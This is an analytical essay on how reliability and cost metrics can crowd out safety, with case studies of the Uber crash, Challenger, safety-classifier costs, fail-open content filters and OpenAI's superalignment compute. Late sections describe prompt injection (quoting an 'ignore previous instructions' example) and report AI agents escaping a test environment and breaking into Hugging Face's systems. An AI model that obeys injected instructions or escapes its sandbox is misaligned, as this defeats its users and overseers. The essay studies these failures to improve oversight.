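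Uber had weakened the other protections. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than ten miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which makes the system look more effective than it would be in practice. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and got both systems working together, so the conflict had been solvable.

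The only remaining protection was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. People are very bad at monitoring an automated system that rarely fails. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, and told the NTSB that the change let it increase the number of test cars.

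This is the best evidence of displacement in the case, because the company gave up a safeguard to do more testing, which it could count. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) suggests, based on a manager's email and other reports, that leaders wanted to log more miles to appear to be making progress. The NTSB gives only the number of cars and the simpler tablet as Uber's reasons for the change.

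Uber also had a camera in every car that filmed the operator, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Over about ten months, the reviews they did carry out caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. An AI company that stores transcripts without reading them neglects a similar safety signal.

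Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also assessed those risks, so it is unclear who would have asked for more reviews. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, one person should not be responsible both for getting the cars on the road and for judging whether they should be there. The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing failures.

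*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes an 890-word email in which a manager raised safety concerns with the head of the division, other executives and lawyers only days before the crash. The timing is striking, but it left executives little time to respond, so the email is limited evidence that they ignored the concerns.

### Was there a target for a smooth ride?

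Press reports gave a more damaging explanation for the suppressed braking. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to take a demonstration ride, and the team feared that a jerky one might get the project shut down. According to *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a post on Brad Templeton's blog about one such report, an order went out limiting the car to one foolish action per demonstration, such as braking for an object that wasn't there. If this is true, Uber set a numerical target for comfort and disabled a safeguard to meet it, which would make this the clearest example of crowding out among these cases.

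The evidence for it is weak. Templeton was commenting on someone else's reporting, and Leftlane News attributes the story to "some former workers". Business Insider had emails and inside sources indicating that the car's makers had prevented the car from braking hard in an emergency. The NTSB confirms that point but does not mention a demonstration. Khosrowshahi later told staff that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. He was admitting that the company was partly at fault, not that it had set such a target.

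The two explanations overlap, because a car that brakes for obstacles that aren't there is both uncomfortable and dangerous. An engineer told to reduce false alarms for safety might write the same code as one told to reduce them for the chief executive. The two would differ in how they handled real alarms. Uber's handling of those looks bad under either explanation, because its design gave the operator no warning when the one-second pause began.

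Uber has since removed the pause and reports no increase in false alarms. By the time of that report, Uber had also improved its software and lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 miles an hour to 25, so the result does not prove that the pause was unnecessary in 2018.

### What disasters leave out

It is easy to find good figures in the records of a company that has just had a disaster, and most writing on the subject starts from disasters. Kroll and colleagues, for example, draw their lessons for AI from a list of catastrophes that includes the Challenger space shuttle and Boeing's 737 MAX. The chemical safety expert Trevor Kletz, whom the Chemical Safety Board cites, observed that many of the companies in his book of accidents had very low injury rates, but a book of accidents leaves out the companies that had low injury rates and no accident.

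Suppose that 700 of 1,000 refineries have good injury rates, 300 have poor ones, and ten of the 1,000 explode. If injury rates had no connection with explosions, about seven of the ten would have had good rates, and investigators could write seven reports on how good figures had hidden a growing danger. Even if good rates were a useful sign, and refineries with good rates were only half as likely to explode, five or six of the ten explosions would still happen at those refineries because there are more of them.

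Disasters can therefore show that an organization can have good figures and still be in great danger, and an investigation can sometimes trace how the figures affected a decision, as with the BP executives who held back. Learning how often good figures mislead requires studying organizations with good figures and organizations with bad ones, whether or not anything went wrong.

Bevan and Hood cite a 2004 study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult critical care. The ratings also did not reflect some notorious failures. For example, the murders of at least 215 patients by Harold Shipman, a family doctor, would not have lowered the local trust's rating.

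The result supports neither side. Hospitals with more stars should have had better critical care if ratings were a good guide to safety in general, and worse critical care if hospitals had won their stars by taking staff and money away from it. Both effects could be present and cancel out, since a well-run hospital may do better at everything while still shifting some effort away from care that the targets don't cover. Separating the two would require measuring that care in the same hospitals before and after the targets were introduced. The comparison between the four countries has the right design for this, but the figures that Bevan and Hood compare are for waiting times, which the targets did cover.

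## When safety checks show up only as delay and expense

Measured and unmeasured goals also compete at AI companies when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the example service adds a safety classifier, a model that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones. That same afternoon, the dashboard shows slower responses, a higher computing bill, and complaints from people whose harmless questions were refused. If the classifier stops someone from taking a dangerous dose, the dashboard doesn't show it.

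In principle, the company could measure the classifier's benefit by switching it off for a random half of its users and comparing injuries between the two groups. Few people would approve of that experiment, and it would take a very long time if the harm were rare.

### What a safety classifier costs

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a practical safeguard of this kind must keep computation and latency reasonable, let users see an answer as the model writes it, and rarely refuse legitimate requests. The system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

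The example service spends $60,000 a day on computing, so a 23.7% increase would cost it $14,220 a day, or about $5.2 million a year. It would also refuse 38,000 more conversations a day. If each refusal counted as a failed request, the additional refusals would use 3.8 times the error budget of a 99.9% SLO. Anthropic said the rise in refusals was not statistically significant, meaning chance could explain it, but a manager planning for 10 million conversations a day would still want to know whether it was real.

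The benefit was visible only because Anthropic built a test for it. In that test, the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden information fell from 86% to 4.4%. Nobody knows how many real attacks this would prevent.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that their system was viable to deploy. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that its overhead had "limited the deployment viability". Several people, including Sharma, worked on both papers. Their view of the same overhead had changed, probably because they now had a system with much less of it. There was no figure for harm prevented to show whether 23.7% was too much.

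Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together. This gave better protection but took 50% more computation. They then put a smaller classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller one reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. It can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing its answer.

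| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the last saving comes from using a probe for the first check instead of a small classifier, because the probe needs almost no compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the small one uses about a third of a unit. It passes 10% of conversations to the larger one, so the pair uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, more than three quarters of it for the first check. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes on 5.5% of conversations, so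 the total falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of what the two classifiers used.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, which would be $600 a day for the example service. The post also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the older design. The last step lowered the bill but raised refusals slightly, which would mean 1,400 more refused conversations a day on the example service.

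OpenAI has sometimes accepted a much larger expense. According to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), models that check content against its safety policies took up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. OpenAI says it often starts with strict policies for new models and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. It gives only the peak figure, so the usual share could be far lower. Still, OpenAI would not have spent 16% on safety checks if it cared only about its computing bill.

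### When the filter itself fails

Safety filters go down like any other software, and engineers have to decide in advance whether traffic should then stop (failing closed) or continue unfiltered (failing open).

Suppose the example service and its filter are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. If the filter fails closed, users get answers only when both are working, which is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8% of the time. Downtime doubles, from 43 minutes a month to about 86, and the service misses its SLO. To meet it, the team would have to raise the availability of both parts to 99.95%. If the filter fails open, availability stays at 99.9%, but about 10,000 conversations a day go unscreened, and no standard chart shows them.

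Microsoft's *Content filtering*, documentation from the time of GPT-4o for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, describes a filter that fails open, meaning that requests complete without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The server then returns code 200, which normally means success, with a note that the contents were not filtered. When a working filter blocks a prompt, the server returns code 400, an error. A dashboard that simply counts error codes therefore records each blocked prompt as a failure and appears to improve when the filter breaks. Many teams leave 400 codes out of their availability figures because they usually mean that the customer sent a faulty request, but then the chart looks the same whether or not the filter is working.

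Promptfoo's guide *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that Google's platform can skip screening and carry on when Model Armor, Google Cloud's screening service, is unavailable. A successful answer therefore doesn't prove that it was screened, and the guide advises customers to track skipped checks separately from clean results.

Failing open can be a reasonable choice. The example service lets through 300,000 unscreened conversations a month. If one in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer, failing closed would prevent about three dangerous answers a month but turn away all 300,000 conversations. If each lost conversation costs the company and the user a combined one cent, preventing each dangerous answer costs $1,000. That is a small amount to prevent an answer that recommends a lethal dose, but a large amount to prevent a rude one. The calculation also changes if some users badly need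 the service, or if the main model's training would have prevented most of the dangerous answers anyway.

A company that chose to fail open after doing this calculation would be accepting a risk. If its engineers chose to fail open only to protect the 99.9% target, the reliability metric would be crowding out the safety signal.

The estimate of three also depends on someone repairing the filter promptly. A filter that fails closed causes a total outage, which pages an engineer in under a minute. One that fails open causes no errors, so it pages nobody unless the team has built a separate alert. If a filter failed open for a week, 70 million conversations would go unscreened, about 700 of them dangerous. The assumption of 99.9% uptime is therefore much more reliable for a filter that fails closed.

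Slow filters create a milder version of the problem. By default, Microsoft's filter checked each chunk of text before the user saw it. Approved customers could choose an asynchronous mode, which showed the text immediately, with the filter running up to about 1,000 characters behind. At 50 tokens a second and about four characters per token, that is a five-second lag, long enough for the model to state a dose. Microsoft told customers that this mode traded safety for speed. OpenAI also runs some safety checks asynchronously to keep its products fast, and says it can still step in when it finds unsafe content.

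According to its more recent documentation, Microsoft still lets only approved customers turn the filters off, which makes it harder to trade safety for speed. But Microsoft also notes that some controls still in preview have no effect on AI agents, even when a customer has assigned them. A customer who misses that passage could believe an agent is screened when it isn't.

### The price of reading conversations

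Filters act during a conversation, but companies also review conversations afterwards, and how many they review depends partly on budget. OpenRouter lists *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a small OpenAI model built for this work, at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. If the model reads 3,000 tokens of conversation and 1,000 tokens of safety policy, then writes 200 tokens of reasoning and a verdict, each review costs 0.036 cents. Reviewing all 10 million conversations would cost $3,600 a day.

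Checking the flags costs more. Suppose, generously, that this model is as accurate as the monitor described earlier, which caught 99% of harmful conversations but wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and needs two minutes per flag, each flag costs $1. For a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, the budget looks like this:

| Share of conversations read | Model, per day | People checking flags, per day | Harmful conversations found per year |
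|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3.60 | $10 | 4 |
| 10% | $360 | $1,000 | 360 |
| All | $3,600 | $10,000 | 3,600 |

Without a model, the same $10,000 a day would pay people to read a random 0.1% of conversations, and they would find about four harmful ones a year. Using the model to check every conversation is therefore better value, although the real model would probably do worse than in the table. OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform the model, and that the time and computing it needs make it hard to run on everything.

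Full coverage still adds $13,600 a day, nearly a quarter of the service's computing bill. A manager who cut coverage to 10% would save about $4.5 million a year, and the company would record 90% fewer harmful conversations. The manager might well get credit for both, although users would be no safer.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Research on the safety of future models is even harder to defend in a budget, because it may not prevent any harm for years. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. To protect this research, the company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to it over the next four years.

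The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that amount. It got a much smaller share through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike's public statement supports part of their account.

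One source told Kahn that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year, a range of readings that an SLO would not allow. Suppose OpenAI's computing capacity was 1 unit in 2023 and doubled every year, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units over the four years. Setting aside 20% of the 2023 capacity every year would use 0.8 units, or 5.3% of the total, while setting aside 5% of it every year would use 0.2 units, or 1.3%.

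The wording also gave OpenAI flexibility. OpenAI promised the computing to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to one team, and expected many teams to contribute. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could technically keep the promise by leaving most of the work until the end, though few people who read the announcement in 2023 would have expected that.

The episode shows that a safety team lost a contest for resources, but not that it lost to uptime or response times. Kahn does not report which projects got the chips. Office politics is another possible explanation. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. The team had lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which fits the crowding-out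 argument better.

OpenAI later spent up to 16% of its computing on safety checks during some launches. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, but the checks had an advantage over the research because OpenAI was using them to release a product. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. Safety teams probably get computing more easily when a launch depends on their work.

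### How cost pressure can improve safety

A safeguard that adds 1% to costs can run on products where one that adds 23.7% would never be approved. On this view, engineers who complain about the cost of safety help users, because their complaints lead to cheaper safeguards that more companies can afford. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are free to download, so a small company can screen conversations without training its own classifier.

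Wrong refusals can be harmful too. A filter that blocks a parent from asking whether a rumour about vaccines is true may leave the rumour uncorrected. Pressure to reduce refusals can therefore protect users as well as revenue.

Anthropic's classifiers support this reply. The cheapest of the four systems also gave the strongest protection in the company's tests, and the researchers might never have looked for it if the 50% increase in cost had not bothered them. The evidence that cheaper safeguards are used more widely is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues show that the cost fell, but they do not show how many more conversations companies now screen as a result.

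The researchers also tested protection each time they cut computing costs, so they would have noticed if a saving had weakened the system. This corresponds to the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model where the employer measures both tasks. A team that watched only the computing bill could have saved money more quickly by setting the probe to pass on 0.5% of conversations instead of 5.5%, which would cut the cost of the larger classifier by about 90%. Refusals would probably fall as well, and the dashboard would not show which dangerous conversations the probe had stopped passing on.

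## How repeated success makes warnings seem normal

A team that screens fewer conversations and sees no harm for a month may take that as proof that lighter screening is safe, and cut screening again. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015; first edition 1996). She told Times Higher Education that conduct outsiders would call deviant can become normal to people inside an organization. In the crowding-out argument, this process explains why people may see a warning, and even investigate it, but still do nothing about it.

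### The shuttle's seals

Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters consisted of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup, and putty shielded the rings from heat. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

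In a 1977 test, before the shuttle had flown, pressure bent the joint open when the designers had expected it to close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol disputed how far the joint opened, and the two sides were still arguing about it when Challenger took off. In December 1982, NASA accepted that the backup ring might not work and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so it waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

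Meanwhile, the boosters that came back from flights showed more and more damage.

| Launch | What engineers found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints | Keep flying, because engineers calculated a maximum loss of 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
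| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot got past the first rings and heat reached a backup ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup lost 0.032 inches | Marshall placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The limit in the second row left a margin of about 5%. By 1985, Thiokol had lowered its estimate of the maximum possible loss to 0.070 inches, so the damage in April was nearly two and a half times that estimate. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, agreed at a hearing that NASA had tolerated more erosion than it had thought possible because it still saw a margin.

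The engineers had an explanation each time. They blamed the April damage on a leak check done before launch. They thought its pressure had been too low to expose a bad ring, so they raised the pressure. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that such fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. But higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the pressure on the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew of this side effect and accepted it to get a better leak check.

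In Vaughan's account, engineers repeatedly found a sign of danger, reviewed it, formally accepted the risk and launched. Each review started from the conclusion of the last one. NASA's reporting system made this worse because it tracked only anomalies that went beyond the experience of earlier flights, so a problem could drop out of the reports by becoming common.

An AI company could build the same weakness into an alert. Suppose the safety filter on the example service times out on 0.05% of conversations, and the alert goes off only if that share grows by more than a fifth in a month. The share could grow by exactly a fifth every month without setting off the alert, and reach 0.45% after a year. By then, 45,000 conversations a day would go unchecked instead of 5,000.

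In December 1985, a Thiokol engineer recommended closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although nobody had solved it. When the commission's chairman asked why, the engineer said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error, but it kept the launch constraint out of Challenger's readiness review.

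### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of the launch was 26°F. The coldest seals on any previous shuttle flight had been at 53°F, in January 1985, and soot had got past the first rings on that flight. In a conference call the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. When NASA asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later the company approved the launch.

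Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could have met that demand. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held the next morning. If Boisjoly had "proved" that the cold would make them all fail, he would have been wrong about those five. The remaining joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

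Existing flight records linked cold to joint damage, but the managers on the call compared only the flights that had suffered damage. These had launched with seals at anything from 53°F to 75°F, so temperature seemed not to matter. Among all flights, only three of the 20 at 66°F or above had damage in the joints between segments, the kind that failed on Challenger, while all four at 63°F or below had it. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is less than 1 in 250.

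All four cold flights came after NASA raised the leak-check pressure on these joints, so both pressure and temperature had changed. Six of the 15 flights since the pressure increase had damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that those six would include all four cold flights is about 1 in 90, which still points clearly to the cold. Boisjoly had no figure to give partly because nobody had put the undamaged flights on the chart.

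### Twenty-four safe returns

Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times and come back every time. By the rule of three, that record rules out only a risk of losing a shuttle above about one in eight per flight.

Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He reported this in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Challenger commission's report. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 safe returns before the Challenger accident did little to show which figure was right. The chance of such a run was 0.99²⁴, or 79%, if the engineers were right, and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who had considered both figures equally likely before the first flight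 should have been only 56% confident in the managers' figure after the 24th. The loss of Challenger on the next flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'.

The record of other rockets was a better guide to the risk of failure. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a mature design might fail once in 50 flights, and great care might bring the rate to just below 1 in 100.

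Counting safe returns also leaves out the boosters' condition. After the cold flight of January 1985, officials noted that the gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which it would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because it was designed not to crack at all. No one understood why the damage to the rings varied, and NASA's formula for predicting erosion fitted the data so loosely that the actual erosion could plausibly have been twice the prediction.

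Feynman found that NASA's standards for the shuttle's main engines had loosened in the same way. At first, NASA let a part fly for only half as long as two test samples had run without failing. Aviation regulators count a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but after blades began to crack, NASA let them run for the full time that the earliest known crack had taken to appear. Later it counted only a broken blade as a failure, and no engine had failed by that definition.

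A long record without failures can be good evidence that a system is safe, but it may not apply to a similar system. The shuttle's joints were partly copied from those of the Titan rocket. More than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure, which puts their risk below about 0.3% per joint. NASA cited this record in support of the shuttle, even though Titan's insulation fitted together tightly enough to keep most of the gas off the O-ring and the shuttle's did not. An AI company that vouches for a new model because its predecessor caused no disaster is also relying on the record of a different system.

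### Gambling, complexity and drift

According to Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's book on Challenger, nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives that they knew to be at risk. Many people instead remember managers who understood the danger and launched anyway to keep to the schedule, which scholars call the "amoral calculator" explanation. The commission leaned towards this explanation. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, it concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan objects, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, that blaming managers draws attention away from what engineers and managers had come to believe together.

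Some of the testimony strongly supports Vaughan. Even Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the launch, said he had felt comfortable flying within the range of past experience. Thiokol's engineers proposed a limit of 53°F, the temperature of the flight whose seals had alarmed them most, so the objectors also based their standard on a flight that had survived.

But some people did see the danger. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering in writing that a failed joint could mean "loss of human life". By December another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, thought the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals, but he told only colleagues on the team working on the problem. Vaughan's account probably describes the organization better than it does every person in it.

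The difference affects the remedy. At Texas City, managers had written warnings of a probable death and largely accepted the danger, so heavier penalties might have changed their decision. A manager who sincerely believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 will hardly respond to a penalty, because they don't expect to face it. Limits that the team cannot adjust, or reviewers from outside the team, would work better in that case.

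Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents" sounds similar but describes a different problem. Perrow argued that in a system with many interacting parts and little slack, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. He called such accidents normal because the design makes them inevitable, even if nobody relaxes a standard. Challenger is a poor example of a normal accident, because one part failed and engineers had been writing memos about it for eight years.

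Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a third process in 1997. Pressure to save money and effort moves everyday work toward the boundary of safe operation through many small savings that each make sense locally. An organization can cross that boundary without anyone having seen a warning, whereas in Vaughan's process people see the warning and explain it away. Rasmussen's pressures could explain why a company wants to screen fewer conversations, and Vaughan's process could explain why the results alarm nobody.

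### Four mechanisms in three disasters

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that four mechanisms produce this drift and that all four now operate at the leading AI labs. One is production pressure, which makes caution harder until the people who want to delay have to justify themselves. Another is false assurance from prior success, where people treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Both are clear in NASA's records.

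Their example of the third mechanism, structural secrecy, is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. In structural secrecy, division of labour and layers of reporting are enough to keep information from the people who could use it, even if nobody hides anything. When a relief valve stuck open, the operators saw contradictory readings and acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition. For years they had dealt with small anomalies through informal workarounds, mostly without reporting them, because they could not treat every one as a crisis. By 1979 the written procedures no longer described how they ran the plant.

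Boeing's 737 MAX illustrates the erosion of independent oversight. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software called MCAS responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing the nose down. To compete with Airbus, Boeing had modified an old design, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines expensive simulator training. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, left much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers when they raised concerns.

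Barkett and colleagues then look for counterparts at AI labs.

| Mechanism | Counterpart at AI labs |
|---|---|
| Production pressure | Rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, makes a safety test that might delay a release look like an obstacle |
| False assurance | Labs treat good benchmark scores and earlier releases without a catastrophe as evidence that the next model is safe |
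| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers, product teams and leaders have different information and incentives, and testers' findings may carry no authority |
| Eroding oversight | Labs write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

False assurance is the closest match to what Vaughan described. The evidence for structural secrecy comes largely from safety researchers who left their companies and criticized them in public. Their accounts deserve attention, but people who resign in protest are not typical employees. Eroding oversight fits least well, because AI labs never had an equivalent of the FAA whose independence could erode. Self-regulation that existed from the start may be just as dangerous, but it is not an example of drift.

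NASA had structural secrecy as well as the first two mechanisms, so Barkett and colleagues understate its problems when they say that the mechanisms appeared singly in the historical cases and appear together in AI. After the cold flight of January 1985, Marshall's managers saw an 18-page briefing that named low temperature as a concern. NASA's top-level review later received a single chart on the matter, which did not mention temperature. The two officials in charge of approving Challenger's launch did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers.

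### Trusting a model with a known flaw

Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) endorses a narrower argument by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, which tricks a language model into doing something it should refuse. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) compares prompt injection to a drive-through customer ordering a burger, then telling the cashier to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash in the drawer. A cashier would refuse, but a model may comply. An attacker can also hide the instruction in a web page or email that an AI agent will read while working for someone else.

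Rehberger complains that companies know this and still let models act on text from strangers. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or drop human review, reasoning that "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. *Agentic AI and Security*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that no AI agent was secure against these attacks and that most developers seemed to be pretending the problem did not exist.

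This case resembles Challenger more closely than the argument about AI labs in general does. Engineers have identified a specific flaw, and security engineering has a long-standing rule against trusting outside input, so there is a standard to depart from. Past success is also weaker evidence here than it was for the shuttle, because every launch put the seals under pressure but most emails contain no attack. Suppose an agent has handled 10,000 emails without trouble, and only three contained an injected instruction. Only those three tested whether it resists attacks, and an agent that obeyed 63% of such instructions would still have a 5% chance of resisting all three.

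Some companies may have weighed the danger and decided that a useful agent is worth the risk, which is perhaps reasonable if the agent can only read a calendar. Rehberger's explanation is more convincing where a company gives an agent more access after each month without an incident, without running any new tests.

### How well the pattern fits AI labs

An organization can only drift from a standard it already has. NASA had a written rule about backups and a design in which no gas reached the O-rings. AI labs have few rules as old or as definite, so a practice that looks like drift may be a first attempt at something new. Barkett and colleagues think the lack of standards makes the problem worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. They may be right about the danger, but the remedy is then to write a standard, which is different from stopping people from loosening an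 existing one.

The labs' own safety policies are an exception. Companies publish their revisions, so researchers can check whether the rules are getting stricter or more permissive. Barkett and colleagues propose testing whether revisions follow new findings about safety, which would suggest that labs are learning, or become more permissive and follow competitors' moves, which would suggest that standards are slipping. The timing will be hard to interpret, though. If rivals release major models at random intervals averaging a month, 63% of revisions would fall within a month after a release by chance. A more permissive rule can also reflect learning, for example when a filter turns out to block mostly harmless questions.

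Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. But researchers interested in the normalization of deviance probably study settings where they expect to find it. Barkett and colleagues concede that the evidence about AI labs is consistent with drift but does not prove it.

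They also concede that people at AI labs are much more aware of such dangers than people at NASA or Boeing were. After the accident, the head of NASA's astronaut office called the O-ring joint "the secret seal" because no one he knew had heard about it. AI companies, by contrast, publish many of their worries. In August 2026, OpenAI published a report on agents that had escaped their test environment during an evaluation the month before and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Such a public failure ought to break a run of false assurance, so a fair test of the theory is whether OpenAI's limits become stricter as a result.

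But NASA's history suggests that awareness may not be enough. In August 1985, officials at NASA headquarters received a briefing that listed every known case of O-ring damage in flight and recommended continuing to fly. The Presidential Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next launch. NASA probably knew the Challenger story as well as any organization, but it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after a decision process that Vaughan considers similar.

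### Green charts as evidence of success

Reliability dashboards could make warnings seem normal sooner by supplying new evidence of success every day. This is an inference from the space shuttle's history, and no published study seems to have examined the effect at an AI company. NASA took nearly five years to complete 24 safe shuttle flights. A dashboard that updates every five minutes collects 8,640 readings in 30 days, and on a well-run service nearly all of them are green.

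A safe shuttle return was weak evidence about the seals, since a bad enough leak would have destroyed the shuttle. A month of good uptime is no evidence about whether an AI system gave dangerous answers, because the server counts those answers as successes. Yet a manager who says the system has been fine for a month may mean both the servers and the answers.

Warnings can come to seem normal even to engineers who have time to read them. NASA and Thiokol gave the seals a great deal of attention, and by August 1985 Thiokol had drawn up 63 possible new designs for the joints. Similarly, a company might read every odd transcript and dismiss each one because everything seems to be going well. This would be crowding out in the strict sense only if good reliability metrics led the company to put less effort into following up on the transcripts.

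Charts can also counter drift. With an SLO, a team compares each day with a limit it set in advance, whereas NASA compared each flight with earlier ones. If the example service plotted its filter timeouts against a fixed line at 0.05%, engineers would see the rise in the first month. The line would stop helping if someone redrew it to match the latest figures.

A company could easily test whether a record of good uptime makes warnings seem less serious. It could give all its launch reviewers the same three odd transcripts, show half the reviewers a month of perfect uptime first, and compare how serious each group rates the transcripts.

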